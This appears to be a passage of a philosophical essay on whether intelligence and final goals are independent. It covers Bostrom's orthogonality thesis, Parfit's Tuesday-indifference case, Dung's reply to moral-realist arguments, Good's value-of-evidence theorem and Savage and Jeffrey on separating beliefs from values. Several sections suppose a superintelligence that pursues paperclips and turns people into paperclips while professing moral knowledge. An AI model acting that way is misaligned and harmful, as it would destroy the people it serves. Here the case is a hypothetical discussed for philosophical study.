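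Finlay takes the most radical position, suggesting that there is no genuine rule of reason about means. He says such a rule would have to pass two tests, which he calls reasonable expectation and possible violation. If a person's end were just whatever she actually pursues, the rule would fail the second test, because nobody could break it. He examines the versions that Henry Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard propose and finds none that passes both tests. On his view, what we ought to do about means comes from our desires.

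Korsgaard's argument could be right without undermining the independence claim. It counts against the view that reason requires only that we take the means to our ends. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for a skill, so he doesn't have to think that reason requires anything. A chess player can be very good at winning even if no rule of reason requires her to win, and a saboteur can be very good at flooding valleys in the same way. Even if Korsgaard is right that agents must see some good in their ends, the saboteur could see some good in floods. To refute the independence claim, she would also have to show that reason forbids his end and that an agent who broke this rule would be worse at prediction or choice.

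### Carroll's regress

Some philosophers answer Korsgaard's challenge by arguing that the requirement to take the means to one's ends has a special status that moral requirements lack. They rely on a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds the premise that if the first two claims are true, the third must be. The Tortoise accepts this too and still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles could keep adding premises forever without success, because the Tortoise doesn't infer anything from the premises he has.

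A similar problem arises if we urge the singing guest to adopt the further end of being instrumentally rational. He might agree but keep singing, because he would not act on that end either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Railton uses the parallel to answer someone who asks why she should be practically rational. By asking, she shows that she already cares whether being rational would serve her ends. The regress also shows that this commitment can't be just one more end, which she could drop if she liked. One reply is that she might instead think of it as an ability. People can sensibly ask why they should exercise an ability, so her question still needs an answer.

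James Dreier argues that nobody could give the guest a reason to do anything, because the guest never gets from an end to a means. A person must therefore be instrumentally rational to respond to reasons at all. From this Dreier draws the bolder conclusion that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". If that were right, it would explain why a follower of Hume may accept the rule about means and reject moral rules.

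The inference looks too quick. Perhaps nobody could argue the Tortoise into a belief, but it doesn't follow that all reasons for belief are arguments of the kind he ignores. Seeing rain through the window gives me a reason to believe that it is raining. Similarly, I may need to be able to take means to an end in order to help a drowning child, but the fact that she is drowning is a reason to help her regardless of what I want. Dreier may have shown that every agent needs instrumental rationality, but a Kantian can accept that and still hold that some reasons don't depend on what the agent wants.

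Korsgaard has used the regress too, though against moral realists. Suppose it is a fact that we ought to take the means to our ends. Someone can ask why she should apply that fact to what she does, and it won't help to cite a second fact, that she ought to apply the first. Realists can answer that anyone who asks this about every such fact hasn't understood what it means to say that she ought to do something. This is a fair answer to the philosophical question, but it wouldn't get someone who fails to act on the fact to do so.

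### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The best-known attempt to find an irrational end is Derek Parfit's, in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a Tuesday. The man would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. Parfit says that the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, and that this is irrational.

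Choosing the agony on Tuesday is consistent with maximizing expected utility. Suppose that the agony counts for 100 and the milder pain for 10, and that he multiplies each future pain by 1, or by 0 if it falls on a Tuesday. The weighted pain is then 0 for the Tuesday operation and 10 for the Wednesday one, so he chooses Tuesday.

When Tuesday comes, though, Parfit's man minds pain as much as anyone. On Monday he might pay £10 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then pay another £10 just after midnight to move it back. One could criticise him for changing his mind without judging which pains matter, but that criticism wouldn't apply to someone who remained indifferent to Tuesday's pain even when Tuesday came.

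Sharon Street has defended such people, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her view that the man seems irrational mainly because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. If his preferences change at midnight, his earlier selves are plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self will try to escape. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. We may then be bothered because one agent is mistreating another.

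Street suggests that if his preferences never change, he might be like a character she calls Indy. Because of some peculiarity in how he evolved, Indy feels detached from pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might feel detached from the heat of burning coals. He has the sensation but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so it is quite reasonable for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy differs from the man in the original example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that he no longer minded pain and work out that it was Tuesday. So he cares about a difference in how pain feels, and the date is only a sign of it. The paper tests this by giving him a choice between two things a machine could do to him. It could cause him intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that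 it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would make him seem less reasonable.

I think of this as a good answer to Indy, but it doesn't refute Street's general position.

A Humean can say that a man who chose the Tuesday suffering would be very strange but would not have made a mistake. The argument against Hume depends on the reader's sense that the man has made a mistake.

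### Procedural and substantive rationality

Philosophers who share that sense disagree about what the mistake is. Procedural rationality means reasoning coherently from the beliefs and ends one has, while substantive rationality also requires having the right ends. If the man's fault is procedural, followers of Hume can criticize him without judging his ends. One suggestion, usually credited to Michael Smith, is that the man draws an arbitrary distinction among his own pains. Parfit answered in *On What Matters* that a distinction is arbitrary only when nothing about the two things gives us a reason to prefer one. If Parfit is right, we can't call the man's distinction arbitrary without already having a view about which ends are worth having.

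*Natural Arbitrariness* (2010), a blog post on this exchange, tries out a definition that doesn't mention reasons. The man fails its test because Tuesdays are a human convention, so he treats two pains differently when there is no natural difference between them. The post then gives a counterexample, someone who cares fully about future agony under a full moon, half as much under a half moon, and not at all under a new moon. This person passes the test because the phases of the moon are natural, but his preferences seem just as crazy.

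A commenter suggested that the moon man is arbitrary by the standards of prudence, which require us to take account of what we will want later. The reply was that prudence is equally arbitrary by the moon man's standards, because it ignores the moon. Saying that prudence is right and the moon man is wrong requires a substantive judgement.

If the moon man is irrational, rationality involves more than procedure. But the example supports that conclusion only because he has made no procedural mistake, so Bostrom can agree with Parfit about such people and still keep the independence claim.

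### From moral truths to moral machines

Moral realism seems to offer a more direct route to the conclusion that a very capable agent would have good ends. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses an argument of this kind, which he attributes to Olle Häggström. It concerns a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at intellectual tasks, and it goes roughly as follows:

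1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. It is possible to know them.
3. A superintelligence would therefore know them.
4. Whoever sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
5. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

The first step is moral realism and the fourth is a strong form of motivational internalism. Neither is a fringe view. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 percent anti-realism. For internalism and externalism, the figures were 41 and 45 percent. If the two questions were unrelated, about 27 percent of these specialists would be both realists and internalists. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others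 to be externalists.

Many internalists also hold a weaker claim than the fourth step. They think that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others accept that a stronger motive can outweigh the moral one, which allows for the overriding desires Bostrom describes.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the third step by comparing moral truths with mathematical truths and with modal truths, which concern what is possible or necessary. The essayist argues that a machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus and know that there can't be a married bachelor. We don't discover either by observing physical objects, so a machine that can work them out should be able to work out moral truths too. The essayist grants that we can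 imagine a brilliant agent who wants only paperclips, but replies that we can also imagine one who is right about everything except evolution, and we don't expect to meet one. The essayist is about 85 percent confident in moral realism and gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about a half.

A commenter on the essay, who is also a moral realist, thinks the comparison fails. The commenter argues that there are many fully coherent sets of beliefs, and that reasoning moves a thinker towards one of them by making their beliefs more coherent. But nothing visible distinguishes the true set from the coherent false ones, and from most starting points a thinker would never reach it. False views about what is possible may turn out to be incoherent, but false moral views don't seem to be. The essayist answered that reasoning not only makes our existing beliefs more coherent but also lets us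 grasp new truths.

Reason may also judge ends, but the comparison with mathematics gives little support to this view in the moral case. A paperclip maximiser would make fewer paperclips if it made mathematical mistakes, such as believing that 2 + 2 = 5, but not if it was mistaken about the worth of paperclips.

The comparison between morality and mathematics also depends on what mathematics is like. Matti Eklund describes a pluralist view on which, roughly, every logically coherent conception of mathematical objects is true of some such objects. If that is right, coherence is enough for truth in mathematics. A similar pluralism about morality would not help the essayist, because a coherent system of values built around paperclips might then have as good a claim to truth as ours.

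### Dung's reply

Dung grants every premise for the sake of argument, including strong internalism, but he thinks the argument rests on a misunderstanding of internalism. His reply starts from amoralists, who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. An amoralist might be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples.

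Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist. They say she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she announces that lying is wrong. She may mean only that other people call lying wrong, or she may lack the concept of wrongness. Internalism, as Dung reads it, is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict how learning more ethics will affect an agent's motives.

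Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for this but implies that the machine wasn't sincerely judging that killing is wrong, which Dung doesn't find comforting.

The argument therefore has a problem between its third and fourth steps. If knowing the moral truths just means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a superintelligence might well know them, but internalism doesn't imply that it would be moved by them. If knowing them means making judgements that already involve being moved, internalism applies, but we no longer have any reason to think that a superintelligence would know them. A defender could insist that a mind without genuine moral judgements isn't really superintelligent, but refusing to call it superintelligent wouldn't make it less capable.

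Dung's reply doesn't work against someone who thinks that understanding morality causes agents to care about it. The essayist seems to believe something like this, claiming that an agent obsessed with paperclips would change its mind once it had felt pleasure and realised how good it was. But that is a claim about how minds work, and neither moral realism nor the meaning of "ought" can establish it.

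### Whether an end is irrational and whether an agent would give it up

Parfit's example is about whether an end is irrational, while the argument about superintelligence is about whether a capable agent would give that end up. The commenter with the spider's web calls indifference to future Tuesdays crazy but thinks a perfectly intelligent agent might keep it.

One could also think that agents would give up an end even if it isn't irrational. Another commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, who rejects moral realism, suggested that people who became better at imagining life as a slave would be less likely to support slavery. That could be true because of how human minds are made, even if there were no moral facts to discover. The commenter doubted that the same applies to turning people into paperclips, since hardly anyone could be so ignorant that learning more would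 change their view of it.

Getting from the first question to the second requires a reason to think that agents who are good at prediction and choice will also respond to reasons for having one end rather than another. The essayist says that most humans suffer from weakness of will and that fully rational machines would not. If being fully rational includes acting on the best reasons, the claim about machines is true by definition, but then we can't assume that a machine superb at prediction and planning would be fully rational. A third commenter objected on these grounds that the argument was circular.

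Watching what agents do wouldn't settle the first question either. If every superintelligence kept its silly end, Parfit could still call those ends irrational. If they all gave them up, Hume could say that something other than reason might have changed their desires.

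## The view that evaluating evidence already involves values

The engineer and the saboteur start from the same prior, read the same gauge and arrive at the same credence. Their values matter only afterwards, when each chooses what to do about the dam. Some philosophers think values matter earlier, while people are still working out what to believe. If so, being good at evaluating evidence requires having some values, and perhaps particular ones.

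Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how philosophers tried to keep values out of the testing of ideas. They separated the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which scientists test them, and held that justification should rest on reason and evidence alone. By the 1950s, several philosophers were arguing that values could not be wholly excluded from justification.

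### How sure is sure enough

Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that their first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

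The dam example works the same way. After a negative reading, the engineer's credence that the dam will stand is about 0.966. Reinforcing it would cost her 10 of the 100 she has at stake, so she needs a credence of at least 0.9 to treat the dam as sound, and hers is high enough. If the work cost only 3, she would need 0.97, and the same reading would not be enough. "Accepting" that the dam will stand amounts here to leaving it alone, which is an action, so accepting a hypothesis does seem to involve values, as Rudner says. But her values enter through the formula for expected utility, where everyone already agreed that they belong.

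Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made an objection along these lines. He agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to make value judgments, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept them. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify a vet inoculating pet monkeys, but not a doctor inoculating children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore fail one of them. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then turn down vaccine he ought to use. A scientific law is even harder to accept on everyone's behalf, because people rely on it in all sorts of decisions. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide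 what to do with it.

If Jeffrey is right, the value judgments that Rudner identified belong to the choice of an action. On the definition of instrumental rationality used here, evaluating evidence ends with a credence, and an agent can reach a credence without deciding whether it is high enough to justify any particular action.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. This sounds evasive, since a scientist who tells the doctor that the probability is 0.97 certainly seems to have accepted something. Jeffrey himself listed the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

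Having a credence is different from making a claim about what it is or should be. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, mention a dog that comes to three paths, smells that its quarry did not take either of the first two, and sets off down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief about the quarry, though it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. Similarly, the engineer can be 96.6 percent confident that the dam will stand, and act on that confidence, without accepting any hypothesis about the number. So Rudner's answer doesn't show that an agent needs values to have credences and act on them.

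The view that evaluating evidence already involves values has more force when applied to a scientist who has to report a number for other people to use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

Real agents also can't assign a credence to every proposition and keep them all updated. The engineer probably assumes that someone calibrated the gauge, and how carefully she checks should depend on how bad a mistake would be. To that extent she does accept hypotheses in Rudner's sense, and so, presumably, would any machine with limited computing power.

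Values can also enter by replacing the prior. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed that people with no basis for assigning prior probabilities choose the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. If the engineer followed Wald's rule, she would reinforce the dam whatever the gauge read, because her loss under that policy is never more than 10, whereas she would lose 100 by leaving a doomed dam alone. She would be acting as if she had started with a credence in failure of at least 0.44 instead of 0.2, because failure is what she most wants to avoid. Jeffrey complained that people who follow this rule implicitly assume that this is the worst of all possible worlds for them, as if nature were sensitive to what they like, though he allowed that such caution might sometimes be wise.

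So values probably shape how real agents handle evidence, at least where they have to take shortcuts or do without a prior. But this doesn't restrict which values they have. Rudner spoke of the seriousness of a mistake "in the typically ethical sense", but his argument works just as well with any other sense of how bad a mistake would be. A saboteur needs some values to decide whether he is sure enough that the guard has gone home, but he can use the ones he already has and consider what being caught would do to his plans.

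### Which evidence is worth having

Some people before Rudner had argued that science involves values because scientists choose which problems to work on. Rudner thought this argument "utterly too frail" and didn't rely on it. The usual reply was that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work and is no part of it. The argument deserves more attention when the subject is how competent an agent can become, because an agent that never looks into something may never know much about it.

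Decision theory gives an exact account of when it is worth gathering more evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. If you are thinking of betting on a horse, you can calculate its chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, or given everything you know. Both calculations may be correct, so it isn't obvious why you should rely on the second. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a short proof. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that several people had reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey, in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a closely related argument in 1931.

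Good proved that an agent can never lower its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses. If e stands for a possible result of looking, then

the sum, over all results e, of P(e) × (the highest EU of any act given e) ≥ the highest EU of any act without looking

The agent on the left can choose a different act for each result, while the agent on the right has to choose one act for all of them. The agent on the left could also choose that act every time, so it can't do worse by its own standards, and it does better if some result would give it good reason to choose a different act.

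Suppose neither the engineer nor the saboteur has read the dam's gauge yet. Both give failure a probability of 0.2 and know that a positive reading has a probability of 0.42.

| | Engineer's best act | Its expected utility | Saboteur's best act | Its expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reading | Reinforce | 90 | Weaken | 90 |
| After a positive reading (chance 0.42) | Reinforce | 90 | Weaken | 90 |
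| After a negative reading (chance 0.58) | Leave alone | 96.6 | Weaken | 90 |
| Average if the agent reads the gauge first | | 93.8 | | 90 |

The reading is worth 3.8 to the engineer because a negative result would spare her the work, so she should be willing to give up as much as 3.8 to get it. It is worth nothing to the saboteur, who will weaken the dam whatever it shows, so he would be right not to check the gauge if that meant walking in the rain.

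This isn't because he wants something bad. If weakening the dam cost him 70 instead of 10, he would leave it alone and hope after a positive reading, and the reading would be worth 5.4 to him, more than it is worth to the engineer. She would have no use for the reading if reinforcing the dam cost her only 3, because she would do it anyway, or if it cost her 50, because she wouldn't do it whatever the result. The reading would be worth the most to her, 9.6, if reinforcing the dam cost 20, because she would have no preference between reinforcing it and leaving it alone before she saw the result.

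So an agent's values determine which evidence is worth examining, but not what that evidence shows. A positive reading raises the probability of failure to 3/7 for the saboteur too, if he sees it.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing it cares about by looking, including time and opportunities, and that looking does not affect whatever the success of its actions depends on. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates in the standard Bayesian way, and knows in advance that it will do so. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In the standard version the agent becomes certain of what it has observed, but Graves proves the same result in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* for an agent whose new information is itself uncertain, such as someone who sees the gauge in poor light.

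Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock is a harder case for the theorem. Its single hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59, but the numbers aren't on the clock. If the hand is at 53, you can tell from a quick look only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. You can bet 60 cents that the number is odd or that it is even, and a winning bet pays a dollar. Before you look, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. After you look, two of the three remaining positions are even, so the bet on even seems to be worth about 67 cents and you buy it, but the number is odd and you lose. You make the losing bet wherever the hand is, so if you look, you are certain to lose 60 cents.

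According to Ahmed and Salow, you can't work out the hand's exact position from the range your glance has narrowed it down to, even though the hand is always in the middle, because you don't know exactly which range that is. They admit that this is controversial, but point out that "look before you leap, if looking is free" is no longer a platitude if it depends on a disputed theory of perception. Even if they are right, the problem comes from the kind of evidence a glance provides. It would arise for anyone who had something to gain from the bets, whether they wanted the dollar for famine relief or for explosives.

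Good's theorem mostly favours the independence claim. The proof works for any utility function, so an agent that meets the assumptions has no reason to avoid free evidence, whatever it wants. This supports Arbital's claim that a paperclip maximiser would study electromagnetism to make more paperclips.

The theorem doesn't imply that every end gives an agent reason to learn a great deal. The saboteur may learn a lot about the guards and very little about cracks. An agent that wanted only to sit still for the rest of the day, and could do so whatever the world was like, would have no practical reason to learn anything. It might update perfectly on any evidence it encountered and still be ignorant of almost everything. But very few ends give an agent so little reason to learn. Almost any ambitious end, good or bad, depends on facts the agent doesn't yet know.

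### Whether following the evidence is only a means

Good's theorem gives the saboteur no reason to read the gauge. But suppose he accidentally sees a positive reading. It seems he should now be more confident that the dam will fail, even though the information is useless to him. If so, following the evidence may involve more than getting what one wants.

W. V. Quine called the theory of how we ought to form beliefs "the technology of truth-seeking", a branch of engineering that tells us how to reach the truth if we want to. Thomas Kelly objected in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003) that what people have reason to believe doesn't seem to depend on their goals in the way this view implies. He describes deliberately avoiding finding out how a film ends before he sees it. If someone blurts out the ending anyway, he surely has a reason to believe it, even though believing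 it serves none of his goals and works against one of them.

Adam Leite replied that we should separate what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. A person can have strong evidence for many propositions that would be pointless to think about, and ignoring them isn't irrational. Kelly answered that if the two could differ, it should sound fine for someone to say that she has overwhelming evidence for a claim but no reason to believe it, yet this sounds like a contradiction.

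Brössel, Eder and Huber (2013), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, try to keep what is right in both positions. They compare reasons for belief with financial reasons. You have a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket if buying it would maximise your expected financial gain, even if you have no interest in money, though in that case the reason gives you nothing to act on. Likewise, evidence gives you a reason to believe something relative to the goal of believing the truth about it, whether or not you have that goal. They think Kelly's example sounds contradictory only because we normally assume that people who talk about reasons for belief want the truth.

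The main example is a man who has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful but loves her so much that he would be better off believing she is faithful. If he manages to believe it, his belief is not epistemically rational, because believing something against strong evidence is a bad way to get at the truth. But it is rational given his actual goals.

Kelly had already considered a similar move and objected that only the goals a person actually holds can affect what is instrumentally rational for her. Brössel and colleagues reply that we can assess people by goals they don't have. For example, a man who gives his money away may be acting irrationally from a financial point of view, and financial rationality is still about means and ends. This is a fair reply, but they concede much of Kelly's position. They agree that the husband's belief goes against the evidence and that wanting to believe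 it doesn't change that. They disagree with Kelly only about whether the husband has a reason to care.

Brössel and colleagues also explain why coherent credences are a good means to the truth. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that the dam will stand and 0.4 that it will fail, which adds up to more than 1. The older argument against him is that he would pay 80p for a bet that returns £1 if the dam stands and 40p for one that returns £1 if it fails, and so pay £1.20 for a certain £1. That argument applies only to people who mind losing money. A newer argument is that if he moved to 0.7 and 0.3, his credences would be closer to the truth whether or not the dam stood. (By one common measure, the sum of the squared distances from the truth, his error would fall from 0.20 to 0.18 if the dam stood and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it failed.) This kind of improvement is possible whenever credences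 break the laws of probability, and only then. So anyone who wants accurate credences has a reason to make them coherent, whatever else they want.

Skipper, in *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality*, goes further in making belief serve our ends. He points out a circle in the view that rational belief is whatever belief is most useful. To know which belief would be most useful, one has to know how likely its consequences are, which requires already knowing what it is rational to believe. He breaks the circle with what he calls evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. He takes this to be a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone ought to think. The rational credences are then the ones with the highest expected utility, calculated from the evidential probabilities and the agent's own utilities. The rational act is the one with the highest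 expected utility given those credences.

Values therefore affect rational credences directly. Suppose that the gauge is positive, but that the engineer could convince herself that the dam is almost certainly safe, and would sleep better if she did. She would then leave the dam alone, which is worth 57.1 on the evidence, instead of reinforcing it, which is worth 90. On Skipper's view, the comforting belief would be rational only if the comfort was worth more than about 33 to her. But the saboteur will weaken the dam unless his credence in failure goes above 0.9, so if no other decision of his depended on that credence, even the slightest enjoyment from setting it at 0.8 would make 0.8 rational.

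Most people would say that the saboteur simply misjudged the evidence, and the definition used here implies the same. On this more familiar view, rational credences just match the evidential probabilities. Skipper objects that this makes it a coincidence that rational beliefs are useful, and so leaves it unclear why we should care about having them. That question may need an answer, but Good's theorem provides part of one by showing that following free evidence can be expected to serve whatever ends one has. Skipper also admits that his view won't appeal to anyone who thinks that practical considerations can never bear on what to believe, and he doesn't try to prove that evidential probability is a plain fact, as his view requires.

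Even on Skipper's view, any ends can go into the calculation. But the view does show that an agent may sometimes serve its ends best by believing something false. If it most wants to go on believing that the dam is safe, it has a reason to be bad at evaluating evidence about the dam. Such ends conflict with competence, much as the desire to be stupid does in Bostrom's example. The conflict is serious only if the agent cares more about its own beliefs than about what it would lose by being wrong. A saboteur who wants the valley to be flooded, and not just to believe that it is, doesn't have this conflict.

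Neither Kelly nor his critics think that competent agents must value the truth for its own sake. Kelly argues that evidence gives people reasons whether or not they want the truth, and Brössel and colleagues think we can judge how well someone follows the evidence without assuming that they want the truth. If competent agents did have to value the truth for its own sake, the independence claim would be harder to defend, because they would all share at least one final end.

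Kelly's view might still help the Kantians. If the saboteur has a reason to believe what the gauge indicates, regardless of what he wants, then some reasons don't depend on anyone's ends, and it becomes harder to dismiss moral reasons just because they wouldn't depend on ends either. A follower of Hume would have to explain why belief and action differ in this respect. One difference is that an agent that ignores its evidence will predict badly, while the saboteur can ignore every reason not to flood the valley and still predict exactly when the dam will fail.

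## Whether beliefs and values can be told apart in a decision-maker

So far, we have stipulated the credences and utilities of the engineer and the saboteur. With real agents, we have to infer what they believe and want from what they do. If several combinations of belief and value would explain the same choices, we may wonder whether beliefs and values are really separate in the agent. The independence claim seems to need them to be separate, because it implies that one can vary while the other stays fixed.

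Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, distinguishes two readings of the expected utility formula. On the realistic reading, its probabilities and utilities measure beliefs and desires that the agent actually has. On the formalistic reading, they are only another way of expressing her preferences. Kim adopts the realistic reading and explicitly assumes that belief and desire are separable, but notes that philosophers disagree about this.

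### What Savage's theorem delivers

The best-known reason for thinking that choices reveal both beliefs and desires is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella results in a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it is dry. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among all such acts satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents her as maximising expected utility. The utility function is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

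A person's preferences could fix a whole set of probabilities. For example, if you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads is more likely. Savage went further and defined "more likely" by preferences of this kind. That can't be quite right as an account of belief, because someone who cared about nothing would have no preference between the two bets but might still think that one side of a bent coin was more likely to come up.

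The inference about the coin also requires the prize to be worth the same to you whichever way the coin lands. Savage's result needs a similar assumption about every outcome and every state. Without it, we can replace the probability P(s) of each state with a different one, P′(s), as long as both are above zero, and multiply every utility in that state by P(s)/P′(s). The two changes cancel out:

P′(s) × [u(o, s) × P(s)/P′(s)] = P(s) × u(o, s)

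Each state then contributes as much as before to the expected utility of every act, so all the choices stay the same. Here are two people deciding whether to take an umbrella:

| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of having the umbrella if it rains | 10 | 20 |
| Value of having the umbrella if it stays dry | −6 | −4 |
| Expected value of taking it | 2 | 2 |

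The first walker thinks rain is twice as likely as the second does. The second cares twice as much as the first about what happens if it rains, and two thirds as much about what happens if it stays dry.

Bets on rain wouldn't separate the two walkers if the second values money in the same lopsided way. Suppose a pound is always worth 1 to the first walker, but to the second it is worth 2 if it rains and 2/3 if it doesn't. A bet that wins a pound if it rains and loses a pound if it doesn't is then worth nothing to either. The first thinks rain is as likely as not, and for the second, 0.25 × 2 equals 0.75 × 2/3. Similarly, someone who pays a lot to insure her house may think a fire is likely, or may just expect to need the money badly if there is one.

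Watching them learn would not help either. Suppose both see a barometer reading that is four times as likely if rain is coming as if it is not. The first walker's credence in rain rises to 0.8 and the second's to 4/7, or about 0.57. Taking the umbrella is then worth 6.8 to the first and about 9.7 to the second. Their figures for every other option differ by the same factor, so the two still rank all the options the same way.

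The engineer at the dam could have started from a prior of 0.75 instead of 0.2. A positive reading would then have raised her probability to 0.9, and with suitably lopsided values she would have made all the same choices before and after she read the gauge. Her choices alone therefore don't show whether her prior was sensible.

Savage's State Neutrality axiom rules out some cases of this kind by requiring an agent to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the state. Someone who prefers lemonade to cocoa on hot days and cocoa to lemonade on cold ones violates it, unless we include the weather in the outcomes, as in "lemonade on a hot day". But Savage also requires preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that gives you "lemonade on a hot day" if the day is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in his framework,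 because it is hard to see how or why a rational agent would form a preference about such an act.

However, State Neutrality doesn't distinguish the two walkers. Doubling the value of everything that happens in the rain doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so if the first walker satisfies the axiom, the second does too. Savage's method adopts the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state, so it would give both walkers a credence of 0.5, which would be wrong for the second. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that this convention has no meaning in terms of choice, so no choice could refute it.

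### Trading probability against desirability

Richard Jeffrey, who thought that scientists should report probabilities and accept no hypotheses, also devised a theory of choice without Savage's impossible acts. In his theory, people have both credences in and desires for propositions, such as the proposition that it will rain, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true:

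Des(p) = the sum, over all the ways pᵢ in which p could be true, of P(pᵢ given p) × Des(pᵢ)

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences meeting certain conditions always fit this formula for some probability function and some desirability function. But many different pairs of functions usually fit the same preferences. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that an agent strictly speaking has no such thing as *the* value function, since it is unique only up to what mathematicians call a fractional linear transformation. Given one pair that fits, we can get another by choosing numbers a, b, c and d and setting

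P′(X) = P(X) × (c × Des(X) + d)

Des′(X) = (a × Des(X) + b) ÷ (c × Des(X) + d)

If c is above zero, the first line makes propositions more probable the more the agent likes them. The second line divides by the same quantity, which shifts the desirabilities to compensate. The numbers must keep every probability positive, make the probabilities add up to 1, and preserve the order of the desirabilities.

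Suppose a student has a credence of 0.4 that she will pass an exam, which she values at 3, and 0.6 that she will fail, which she values at −2. Setting a and d to 1, b to 0 and c to 1/6 turns her into a second student, with a credence of 0.6 in passing, valued at 2, and 0.4 in failing, valued at −3. The first student expects to fail, while the second expects to pass but would take failure harder. They still have the same preferences about everything. If hiring a tutor would raise the chance of passing to 0.5 by the first student's estimate, it would raise it to about 0.69 by the second's, and both would rank the tutor in the same place among their other options.

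This trade has a limit. If the first student could imagine an outcome worth −6, the second would have to give it a probability of zero, and anything worse a negative probability. So if an agent's desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, no such trade would be possible, and her preferences would fix her probabilities.

Economists who think that choices are our only evidence about beliefs have reason to dislike this result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory gets this exactly right, because we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine what someone believes. He proposes adding conditions on the agent's judgements about which things are more likely than others. Elliott's *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*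 takes a similar approach and shows that, under certain conditions, preferences and comparative judgements of confidence together fix a single probability function. This seems a natural solution, since we could ask the student whether she thinks she is more likely to pass than to fail. An honest answer would let us tell the two descriptions apart, though it would be a report of her beliefs and not a choice between options.

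### Lewis on desire as belief

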